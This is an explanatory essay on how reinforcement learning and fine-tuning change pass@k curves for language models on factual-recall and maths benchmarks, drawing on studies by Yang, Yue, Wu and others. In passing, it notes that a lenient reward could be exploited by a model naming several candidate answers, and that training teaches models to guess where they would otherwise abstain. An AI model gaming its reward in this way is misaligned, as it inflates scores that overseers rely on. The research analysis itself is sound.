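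The exact zeros in this example are an idealisation. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every sequence of tokens some probability will solve every problem with unlimited samples. Language models do give every sequence some probability at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. In practice, zero means a probability too small to matter at any number of samples researchers can draw. On one set of programming problems, for example, none of the Pythia models produced a correct solution in 10,000 attempts per problem. If the 10 new facts had started at a probability of one in a billion, B's gap would also close in principle, but only beyond a billion samples per question.

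### Reading the plot sideways and upwards

The horizontal distance between two curves shows how much training reduces the number of attempts needed to reach a given score. After training A, the model answers 34.2% of questions correctly with a single attempt. Before training, it needs about 20 attempts to match that, so training cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 20 at this score.

The factor is smaller at higher scores. To match A's score at 16 attempts, the before-training model needs 112, a factor of 7. To match its score at 256, it needs about 1,285, a factor of 5. For a single question the factor is the same at every score, but here training shifted the questions' curves by different amounts. It shifted those of the 0.03 questions, which dominate the lower part of the benchmark's curve, by a factor of 23, and those of the 0.002 questions, which dominate the top, by a factor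 of 5. A statement like "training is worth 20 samples" is therefore incomplete without the score at which it applies.

If training shifted every question's curve equally, the factor would be the same everywhere and the benchmark's curve would keep its shape. Brown and colleagues found something close to this among models from the same family. On a logarithmic axis, the curves were S-shaped with similar slopes and different horizontal positions, so going from one given score to another took roughly the same multiple of the budget for each model. However, they compared different models, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions may not shift every question's curve equally.

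For training B, the horizontal distance eventually becomes undefined, because the model scores 77.4% at 1,024 attempts after this training and the before-training model can never get above 70%.

The vertical distance between the curves shows how many more questions one model is expected to solve than the other at a given budget. On a 100-question benchmark, a gap of 10.5 points means the after-training model is expected to solve 10.5 more questions. This is a net figure. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) explains that when researchers draw exactly as many answers per question as the largest k on the plot, the gap at that k is the number of questions only the after-training model got right, minus the number only the before-training model got right, divided by the size of the benchmark.

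Chance can inflate both numbers. After training B, the 20 questions at 0.002 are exactly as hard as before. With 256 attempts, each model has a 40% chance of solving each one, so in a typical run about five would count as gained and five as lost. Together with the 10 new facts, a researcher would see about 15 gains and 5 losses. The net figure of 10 is right in this example, but about five of the 15 gained questions would not be new facts. After training A, a researcher would see about 11 gains and at most one loss, and none of those gains would be a new fact.

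### Why sharpening makes curves cross

Neither A nor B can have a lower pass@k than the before-training model at any k, because neither lowered p on any question. Dragoi and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. Two pass@k curves can therefore cross only if the Cover@τ curves cross too. Chen Yang adds that the pass@k curves cannot cross more times than the Cover@τ curves do.

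The curves can therefore cross only if some questions become harder. Suppose, on the same 100 questions, training C raises the 0.9 group to 0.95 and the 0.03 group to 0.3, but lowers the 0.002 group to 0.0002.

| Attempts (k) | Before | After C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 28.0% |
| 16 | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| 80 | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 58.0% | 51.0% |
| 4,096 | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| 40,000 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

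The curves cross at about 80 attempts, after which the before-training model scores higher. The loss on the 20 hardest questions lowers pass@1 by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the gains on other questions are much larger. At pass@256, those gains add almost nothing, and the loss accounts for nearly all of the difference between the curves. The curves meet again at tens of thousands of attempts, because both models have p above zero on the same 70 questions. A crossing therefore shows that some answers have become harder to sample, but it does not by itself show that the model has lost them.

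Sharpening produces this pattern because it moves probability towards the answers that were already most likely, whether right or wrong. Lowering the sampling temperature does the same, which is why temperature alone could make curves cross in the Marlund example. The effect on a question depends on how likely the correct answer is compared with each of the wrong ones.

Two questions can both have p = 0.03 but respond differently when the temperature is halved, which squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. In the first, a single wrong answer has the other 97%, and p falls to about 0.001. In the second, 97 wrong answers have 1% each, so the correct answer is the most likely one, and p rises to about 0.085. Averaged over the two questions, pass@1 improves from 3% to 4.3%, while pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 61%.

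Chen Yang derives the same dependence for an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and a KL term. The log-odds of a correct answer after training equal a multiple of the log-odds before training, plus a constant that comes from the reward and a term specific to the question. When training sharpens the distribution, the question's term is lower the more the probability of a wrong answer is concentrated on a single answer.

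If the individual term were the same for every question, a single rule would link p before training to q, the success probability afterwards:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\gamma$$

When β is above 1, this rule raises p for questions easier than a break-even point and lowers it for harder ones. For β = 2 and γ = 4, the break-even point is p = 0.018, so a question at 0.03 rises to about 0.05 and one at 0.002 falls to about 0.0002. Training C has this general form.

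A single rule probably oversimplifies, as the pair of questions at 0.03 suggests. Chen Yang tested it on 20 sets of results, mostly from mathematics, and rejected it on all of them, because questions that were equally difficult before training differed widely in difficulty afterward. Such a split lowers pass@k at large k even when hard questions improve on average. Two questions at 0.01 each have a pass@256 of 92%. If training moves one to 0.1 and the other to 0.0001, their average p is five times higher, but their average pass@256 falls to 51%, because the first rises only to nearly 100% while the second drops to 2.5%.

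Not every trained model shows a crossing. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found one at 64 samples for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, but none for a 32-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training. Raising the temperature or loosening the top-p cut-off restored some of the trained models' performance at large k, as expected if sharpening had caused part of the loss.

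A model can learn new facts even when its pass@k falls at large k. If training C had also taught the model five answers it could not produce before, raising the probability of each from 0 to 0.5, its pass@256 would be 56%, still 2 points lower than before training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue similarly that a lower pass@256 on reasoning problems after reinforcement learning does not establish that the model gained nothing, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others.

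### Where the before-training probability comes from

If p was above zero before training, the before-training curve for that question will approach 1 as k grows, and any lead that training created will disappear. This is true whatever the reason p was above zero.

The two curves may draw together because the model had stored the fact before fine-tuning but recalled it poorly, or because it was guessing. Suppose a model knows nothing about Edda Marlund except that her name sounds Norwegian, and it guesses evenly among 100 Norwegian towns. Its chance p of giving the correct answer, Drammen, is 1%, and its pass@256 is 92%. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it the answer, which was not in its weights before, and p rises to 90%. The gap between the curves is 89 points at one attempt, 8 points at 256 and practically zero at 1,024. A model that had stored Drammen all along but produced it only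 1% of the time before fine-tuning would give the same two curves.

The shape of the curves therefore can't show whether training made a fact easier to recall or taught it. The narrowing gap that Yang and colleagues observed fits easier recall, but it would also have appeared if training had supplied answers that the model could previously only guess. They screened the test questions against the training set, which is separate evidence that training did not supply the answers.

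## What reinforcement learning did to factual recall curves

Yang and colleagues plotted curves for three open models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The models answered with a single entity, without reasoning first.

They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark, using 10,000 questions from Natural Questions or TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA or 2,000 from SimpleQA. They sampled 40 answers per question, so a run on 10,000 questions produced 400,000 answers for the judge model to grade. The KL term had a very small weight (0.001), which left the models fairly free to move away from their starting point. Every run used the same settings, so the gains do not depend on tuning the method to one model or benchmark.

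### Accuracy with greedy decoding

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy for every model on every benchmark except SimpleQA.

| Benchmark | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

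Yang and colleagues put the average relative gain at about 27%. That figure includes SimpleQA, and without it the average is 36%.

Larger models gained about as much. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 rose from 25.2% to 41.9% with 14 billion parameters, from 27.9% to 42.1% with 32 billion, and from 34.6% to 49.6% with 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version scored about as well after training as the 72-billion-parameter version did before training. Replacing GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, made little difference.

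The other training methods did much less on two of the three benchmarks where anything worked. This table gives the average change across the three models, in percentage points:

| Training method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.4 | +1.3 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO | +0.7 | +1.6 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | +4.9 | +3.6 | +4.4 | 0.0 |
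| Reinforcement learning | +14.4 | +9.3 | +6.5 | −0.1 |

On Natural Questions, models trained with supervised fine-tuning quickly learned the training answers but hardly improved on new questions. DPO barely improved accuracy on training or new questions. Rejection fine-tuning was unstable, and Llama's accuracy collapsed after an early peak. On PopQA, though, supervised fine-tuning achieved four-fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning.

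No method helped on SimpleQA. After reinforcement learning, scores rose or fell by 6 to 17 questions out of 2,192, which could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since a model that answers 5% of questions correctly mostly produces groups of five wrong answers. Sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other benchmarks, where rewards were plentiful, also gained little on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues also suggest that SimpleQA largely exceeds what models of this size know, which fits these transfer results better.

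### The curves up to 256 samples

On Natural Questions, one or two samples from a trained model often matched 16 or 32 samples from the same model before training. Training therefore cut the attempts needed at the lower end of the curve by a factor of 8 to 32. The trained models stayed ahead at every budget up to 64 samples, but the gap had narrowed substantially by 256. The curves for TriviaQA and PopQA had the same pattern.

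Before training, a question with a 5% chance of a correct answer per attempt already had a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. The lead at 64 samples must therefore come mainly from correct answers whose chance per attempt was below 5% and that became easier to sample.

Yang and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a sign that the models could already produce most of the facts that training brought out. They describe the change as a shift of probability from the model's unlikely answers to its most likely ones. This interpretation needs other evidence, because any question with p above zero before training contributes to the narrowing, even if the model was only guessing.

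### Which failed questions training repaired

Some of that support comes from test questions that the models got wrong under greedy decoding before training. Yang and colleagues grouped these questions by accessibility, again measured with 128 samples, and calculated each group's repair rate, the share of its questions that the trained model answered correctly under greedy decoding.

On Natural Questions, the repair rate rose steeply with accessibility. It was about 52% for questions with 9 to 16 correct answers in 128 samples, and about 84% for those with 65 or more. Yang and colleagues call questions with no correct answer in 128 samples inaccessible@128, and training still repaired 6–13% of these, depending on the model. They found the same pattern on TriviaQA.

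Almost any change to the weights would produce some of this slope. If the correct answer is close behind the leading one, a small random shift can put it first, while a correct answer far down the list needs a large shift. But random shifts would also make the model fail many questions it had been getting right. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 percentage points, so training must have corrected many more answers than it made wrong. It had to correct at least 16–23% of the answers that were wrong before training.

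The 84% figure is for questions on which more than half the samples were correct but the greedy answer was wrong. It is hard to interpret because variation in wording can cause this mismatch. Suppose a model answers "Drammen" 30% of the time, "The town of Drammen" 25% of the time and "Bergen" 45% of the time. It is right in 55% of samples, but greedy decoding starts with the most probable token and answers "Bergen". Training the model to name the town without any preamble would raise "Drammen" to 55% and correct the greedy answer, without changing how strongly the model favours Drammen over Bergen.

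The repairs among inaccessible@128 questions are the most surprising part of the analysis. These questions were not in the training set, so the models never received a reward for answering them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the facts were present but deeply suppressed. The repairs do not require any new facts, because a model can have a small but useful probability of answering correctly and still give no correct answers in 128 samples. However, they do not establish that the facts were stored, because a better guess would also count as a repair.

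### Which training questions helped most

Yang and colleagues also sorted the training questions by accessibility and trained new models on one group at a time. They did this for all three models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, cutting the groups to equal size. They measured each result as a share of the gain from training on the full set:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{subset}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

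| Training questions | Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Average share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible@128 | 0 | 83% |
| Partially accessible | 3–64 | 70% |
| Highly accessible | 65 or more | 31% |

They left out questions with one or two correct answers as too hard to tell apart from noise.

Inaccessible@128 questions made up only about 18% of the training data. Yang and colleagues write that these questions "drive" 83% of the gain, but each of the three shares they report comes from a separate training run, so the shares add up to 184% rather than 100%. Training on the partially accessible questions alone also produced most of the gain. Combining the two groups recovered the full gain on average, but Yang and colleagues cut the combined sets to a separate common size, so the comparison with the single groups may partly reflect the amount of data.

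The weak result for highly accessible questions follows from how GRPO works. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, 59% of its groups of five contain only correct answers and give no training signal. But by the same reasoning, inaccessible questions should show an even weaker result. At a success probability of 0.5%, about 97.5% of groups contain only wrong answers, and if that probability never changes, the chance of at least one correct answer across all 40 samples is 18%.

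For all three models, the average reward on inaccessible@128 questions started near zero and climbed steadily during training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training reinforcing the rare correct answers that turned up. Updates from the other questions in the group probably helped too. Once correct answers appear, inaccessible questions can also provide a training signal for longer than questions the model already answers well, because they have the most room to improve.

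A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples might be a fact the model knows but rarely recalls, or it might be a lucky guess. Reinforcement learning rewards both equally, and if it reinforces a lucky guess, the model learns a new fact. So reinforcement learning can teach a model facts about the questions it trains on, even though it doesn't supply the answers.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model false statements. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models to reason before answering, rewarding only the final answer. They took false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tracked how often the model chose the false statement during training. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average after the model had been rewarded, compared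 with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Memorisation was almost as strong for statements the model had retracted in the same piece of reasoning. The direct answers in Yang and colleagues' experiments contain no reasoning to memorise, but the result shows that this kind of training can add new content to a model. The held-out test questions are therefore much better evidence than the rewards during training for the claim that it only redistributes probability.

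### Could training have supplied the tested answers?

Yang and colleagues compared each test question with the ten most similar training questions to find overlap. If a pair was similar enough, they used a judge model to check whether both questions asked for the same fact, meaning the same relation for the same subject. They removed the test questions that did overlap, which were 310 of the 3,610 from Natural Questions and 511 of the 11,313 from TriviaQA.

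The screening rules out direct teaching of the tested facts, apart from any it missed, but not teaching of closely related ones. Under the judge's instructions, "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" count as different facts because their subjects differ. A model rewarded for answering "J.K. Rowling" to one could well become more likely to give the same answer to the other.

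Supervised fine-tuning provides a rough check on how much of reinforcement learning's gain came from related facts in the training data. It used the same training questions and showed the model every reference answer, so it should have benefited at least as much if such facts were a major source of the gain. On Natural Questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 1.4 points, compared with 14.4 for reinforcement learning.

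### More than sharpening

Majority voting tests another explanation, that training only made the models give their most common answers more often. If so, asking the model from before training the same question many times and taking the most common answer should give about the same improvement. On the Marlund question, both majority voting and this kind of training would almost always give Bergen.

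Yang and colleagues found that voting over 32 samples gave only marginal gains, and using 8, 16 or 64 samples instead made no meaningful difference. Reinforcement learning must therefore have gone beyond sharpening and changed which answer was most likely on many questions.

The test counts answers by their text after minor clean-up, so "Drammen" and "The town of Drammen" would split the vote even though they mean the same thing. If the right answers came in more varied wordings than the wrong ones, voting by meaning could have done better. Training could also have taught the model to word its answers consistently.

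### Wording and level of detail

Even a judge model may mark an answer wrong for its level of detail, for example if the reference gives a full date and the answer gives only the year. Training that taught the tested model to give full dates would then raise accuracy without improving recall.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason about TriviaQA questions before answering. Their algorithm, similar to GRPO, sampled eight responses per question. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer was identical to the reference and 0.5 if its answer only contained the reference. It lost 0.1 if it left out the required answer tags.

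They scored the results by exact match and by a looser measure called extracted recall, in which another model picks out the single answer stated most confidently in the response. That answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Benchmark | Exact match | Extracted recall |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
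| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 27.1 points under exact match and 9.9 under extracted recall, so almost two-thirds of the exact-match gain came from wording rather than recall. The proportion was similar on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, the gain in extracted recall was not statistically significant, which matches the failure Yang and colleagues saw there.

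Yang and colleagues used a judge that accepts different wordings, so their results should be closer to extracted recall. But compared with human graders, the judge wrongly rejected 11 of 100 answers the model gave before training and 5 of 100 it gave afterwards, so several points of the measured gains may come from clearer answers rather than better recall.

Two of their comparisons suggest that wording is not the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning showed the models thousands of reference answers with the expected wording and level of detail, but barely improved scores on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward, which accepts only the expected wording, raised scores by only 1 to 4 points. However, either method could have taught the right wording and still failed for another reason, because exact-match rewards are sparse and supervised fine-tuning can damage recall.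 When Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned their model on TriviaQA answers, it scored about 26% on a recall measure. Before fine-tuning, with its reasoning switched off, the model had scored 45% in extracted recall.

Wording and recall may also be less separate than this suggests. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models the capitals of invented countries in two stages. One model first saw a set of capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while another saw them in five forms, including questions and commands. Both then learned a new set of capitals from statements alone and could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. Given "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first model never produced the right capital, while the second did so 97.7% of the time.

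The first stage helped even when its facts were false. Averaged over two unfamiliar forms, accuracy was 1.2% after training on statements alone and 68.1% after training on another form with the wrong capital for every country. The models could not have learned any true capitals from this, so they must have learned how to get from a kind of request to a stored fact. If reinforcement learning did something similar for short questions, it would teach a format and improve access at the same time. The effect is probably smaller in Yang and colleagues' models, which had already seen many questions during instruction tuning.

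Similarly, in mathematics, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training runs mainly teach formatting that brings out existing ability. Training fixed the model's answers to 29 grade-school word problems, but the model could already solve all of them within 64 samples before training.

### Better guesses

Training could also make a model better at guessing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes recall failures, where a model has encoded a fact but cannot produce it, from correct answers about facts the model has not encoded. Those answers might come from inference or an educated guess. Yang and colleagues use "redistribution" to mean the repair of recall failures, but their accuracy figures would also rise if the models learned what kinds of answer a benchmark tends to have.

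This is most plausible on PopQA, which has only 16 kinds of relation. Yang and colleagues split its questions at random, so the same templates appear in training and testing. A model could learn which occupations or sports are common answers and guess accordingly. Supervised fine-tuning can teach those frequencies just as well, which may be why it came so close to reinforcement learning there. The gap between the two methods was ten times as large on Natural Questions, which has no such templates.

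The reward also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Atmakuru and Goyal found that when training rewarded a response containing a false statement, the model became 7.23% less likely on average to abstain when later asked about that statement. Any model that had declined to answer some questions before training would gain accuracy just by attempting them.

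Ma and Hewitt had trouble separating guessing from recall even when they read the model's reasoning. Training raised the average length of that reasoning on TriviaQA only from 94 to 107 tokens. When training corrected an answer, the model often just named the right one sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model considered Tagore and settled on an invented writer before training, but immediately answered Rudyard Kipling afterward. They write that the model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately". But someone could hardly guess Kipling from the form of the question, so at least in this case the model had probably stored the fact.

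Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of guessing by answer type in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They took PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B had failed three times and sorted them by how often the subject and answer appear near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They trained the model on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appear together there, then tested it on 208 whose subject and answer appear together more than 100 times. The training and test questions shared no relations, so learning which occupations are common answers, for example, could not help with a question about birthplaces.

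After reinforcement learning, the model answered 21 of the test questions correctly (10.1%). With supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead, it answered two (1%). A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 7.05% correctly with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning.

This is good evidence for improved access, though on a small scale. The 95% confidence interval for the 10.1% runs from about 7% to 15%. The score before training is zero only because Zhang and colleagues selected questions the model had failed, and it would probably have answered a few of them correctly on another try. Dolma is only a stand-in for the text Qwen's developers used. Finally, any response that contained an acceptable answer earned the reward, so a model could exploit it by naming several candidates.

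Zhang and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues about why reinforcement learning works better than the alternatives. Yang and colleagues credit the combination of fresh samples from the model and a penalty for wrong answers, because rejection fine-tuning, which discards wrong answers, did worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, rejection fine-tuning scored 9.62%, one fewer correct answer than GRPO. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues drew new samples for every batch, while Yang and colleagues drew them once per pass through the data. GRPO's score fell to 7.69% when Zhang and colleagues refreshed its samples only once per pass, and to 3.37% when they used samples from the original model throughout.

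### Transfer to other questions

If training improves access to facts in general, it should help on benchmarks other than the one it used. Yang and colleagues again removed shared facts and found that training Qwen on one benchmark led to notable gains on the other in every pair that did not include SimpleQA. The results for Llama and OLMo were similar. This makes it unlikely that the models learned only the conventions of a single benchmark, though all the benchmarks reward short, specific answers. Ma and Hewitt's gain of 4.2 points on Natural Questions after training on TriviaQA also suggests a general improvement, but Zhang and colleagues object that Ma and Hewitt's experiment does not separate better access from exposure to the facts in the training questions.

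In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Yang and colleagues' method as a baseline for their own and found almost no transfer. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions, from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA and from 18.0% to 18.3% on PopQA. Qwen3-8B gained about one point on each.

Ying and colleagues' experiment was not a replication, because they gave the model a few retrieved facts with each question, in both training and testing, after removing any that contained the answer. HotpotQA questions also require the model to combine facts. Training under these conditions may teach a model to use the supplied facts instead of recalling facts from memory. Even so, rewarding correct answers to factual questions was not enough to improve recall on other benchmarks, which limits how general the effect can be.

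## Curves that cross, stay apart or widen

On factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that the trained model started well ahead, but the two curves drew together by 256 samples. In some other comparisons, the original model overtakes the trained one as the number of samples grows. In others, the trained model keeps its lead or extends it. The studies differ in their tasks, length of training, sampling settings and whether the model reasons before it answers, and any of these can change the pattern.

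### Crossing in mathematics, code and images

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems with images. In all three areas, the trained models generally did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In mathematics, this usually happened within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has 272 quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved about 24 more problems than its trained version (about 9 percentage points) at 128 attempts, the most tested on that benchmark.

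Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 competition problems. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the original had not. They conclude that the original model sets an upper limit on what its trained version can do. The lists support this better than the crossing of the curves, which only reflects totals, but they cover few problems.

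The crossing also depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
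| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Even in Yue and colleagues' own experiments, the curves had not always crossed by 256 attempts. Of the five other algorithms they tried, three matched or slightly exceeded the original model at 256 attempts on Omni-MATH, and all five exceeded it on MATH500.

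Training length may not explain why the factual curves behaved differently. Yang and colleagues made eight passes through their questions, compared with roughly ten in the first 150 steps here. But they had more questions and sampled 400,000 answers, which is closer to the roughly 460,000 that 450 steps would produce. The KL term is also an unlikely explanation. When Yue and colleagues added one with the same weight Yang and colleagues had used, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably.

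The sampling settings probably matter more. Yue and colleagues used a top-p cut-off and a lower temperature than Yang and colleagues. If training raises the probability of the most likely token at some step from 90% to 96%, a cut-off of 0.95 removes every alternative at that step, however many attempts are sampled. The tasks also differ. Stating a birthplace takes only a few tokens, whereas a mathematical solution can run to thousands and reach the answer by several methods. Training that favours one method may leave the model unable to solve problems that need another.

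### Questions gained and lost

A small gap between two curves can hide many changes in which questions a model solves, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gained and lost questions separately in *The Invisible Leash?*. A question was gained if only the trained model produced a correct answer within the allowed number of attempts, and lost if only the original model did. They mostly allowed 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question, but used 256 for the OLMo model.

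| Trained model | Questions | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5B, version 2) | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. If training changed nothing, chance would still produce some gains and losses, in roughly equal numbers. The Phi-4 model's 16 gains and 23 losses could therefore easily be noise, but ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are too uneven to be easily explained by chance.

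ProRL's developers designed it for prolonged reinforcement learning and argued that such training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. *The Invisible Leash?*, four of whose eight authors had also worked on ProRL, reports that prolonged training did let the model solve some new problems, but that it could no longer solve more than three times as many others with the same number of samples.

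The benchmarks included 433 factual questions from SimpleQA. With 2,048 attempts per question, the first version of ProRL answered 18.0% of them correctly at least once, compared with 23.3% for the original model. It answered 3 questions that the original missed, and missed 26 that the original answered. The 7-billion-parameter AceReason model gained 10 and lost 23, and the other three models tested on SimpleQA had smaller losses that could be due to chance. These models were trained for reasoning, so nothing rewarded them for keeping rare facts accessible, whereas Yang and colleagues rewarded factual answers directly. Each model's SimpleQA results come from a single, large number of attempts, so they do not show whether the curves crossed or the trained model was behind at every number of attempts.

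All three patterns can appear in a single pair of models. Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles used in ProRL's training.

| Puzzle | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring (hard) | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 1 | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Family relationships | 1 | 14% | 84% |
| | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

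The curves meet on graph colouring, stay apart on Boxnet and cross on family relationships. All three rows come from the same training run, so differences in algorithm, model size or length of training cannot explain these patterns. The patterns must depend on how that run changed the chances of success on each puzzle's questions.

Boxnet answers have to follow a strict format, and Wu and colleagues suggest that part of the fine-tuned model's lasting lead may come from following it more reliably, although they had already repaired common formatting errors before grading. They also suggest that the original model could do each part of the task but rarely got every part right in the same answer. If a solution needs ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once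 in three. Better reliability on familiar steps can therefore look like a new ability at any practical number of attempts.

Rewarding correct answers does not alone explain the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k cannot fall at any k under an idealised update that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. With a factor of 9, Drammen's 3% in the Marlund example becomes about 22%. Real updates are estimated from a few samples and change weights that all questions share, so a gain on one question can make another harder.

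Their measurements also cast doubt on Yue and colleagues' way of correcting for lost variety, which was to match the two models' token entropy by raising the temperature. ProRL's average token entropy on mathematics was already higher after training than before (0.52 against 0.44), but the entropy of its final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. The model varied the wording of its reasoning more but reached fewer different conclusions. Matching token entropy therefore does not guarantee that two models' answers are equally varied.

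### Raising the curve at large k

Some kinds of training do raise the curve at large k. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which means it learned from solutions written by a much stronger reasoning model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. Its curve stayed well above the original model's at every value of k. Distillation supplies solutions that the smaller model might never have sampled.

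Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, the variant of GRPO described earlier, using the same starting model and mathematics dataset. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the original model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. At that number of attempts, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 28 problems that the original model did not, and failed on 18 that the original model solved. For DAPO, the figures were 12 and 34. The results for supervised fine-tuning were similar on most of the other mathematics benchmarks.

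Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two approaches. Their starting point was the all-wrong group, which gives GRPO no signal on the problems a model most needs to learn. They trained in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how soon a correct answer appears.
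2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it solves only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but still has enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Cai and colleagues report that pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The five original models had failed on 538 problems in total within 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 350 problems overall, so they had lost about 38 that they could solve before.

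This result counters the claim that a model trained partly with reinforcement learning cannot beat its original at large k. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the recipe also uses solutions from a teacher. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning also uses a different selection of problems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

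The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the original models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, got only 15.2% of MATH500 right with one attempt, while Wu and colleagues measured 85% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem may have lowered the larger model's score. If so, training could raise even pass@256 by teaching the model to finish its answers in an acceptable form. For another model, ordinary reinforcement learning alone raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

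### Reasoning switched on and off

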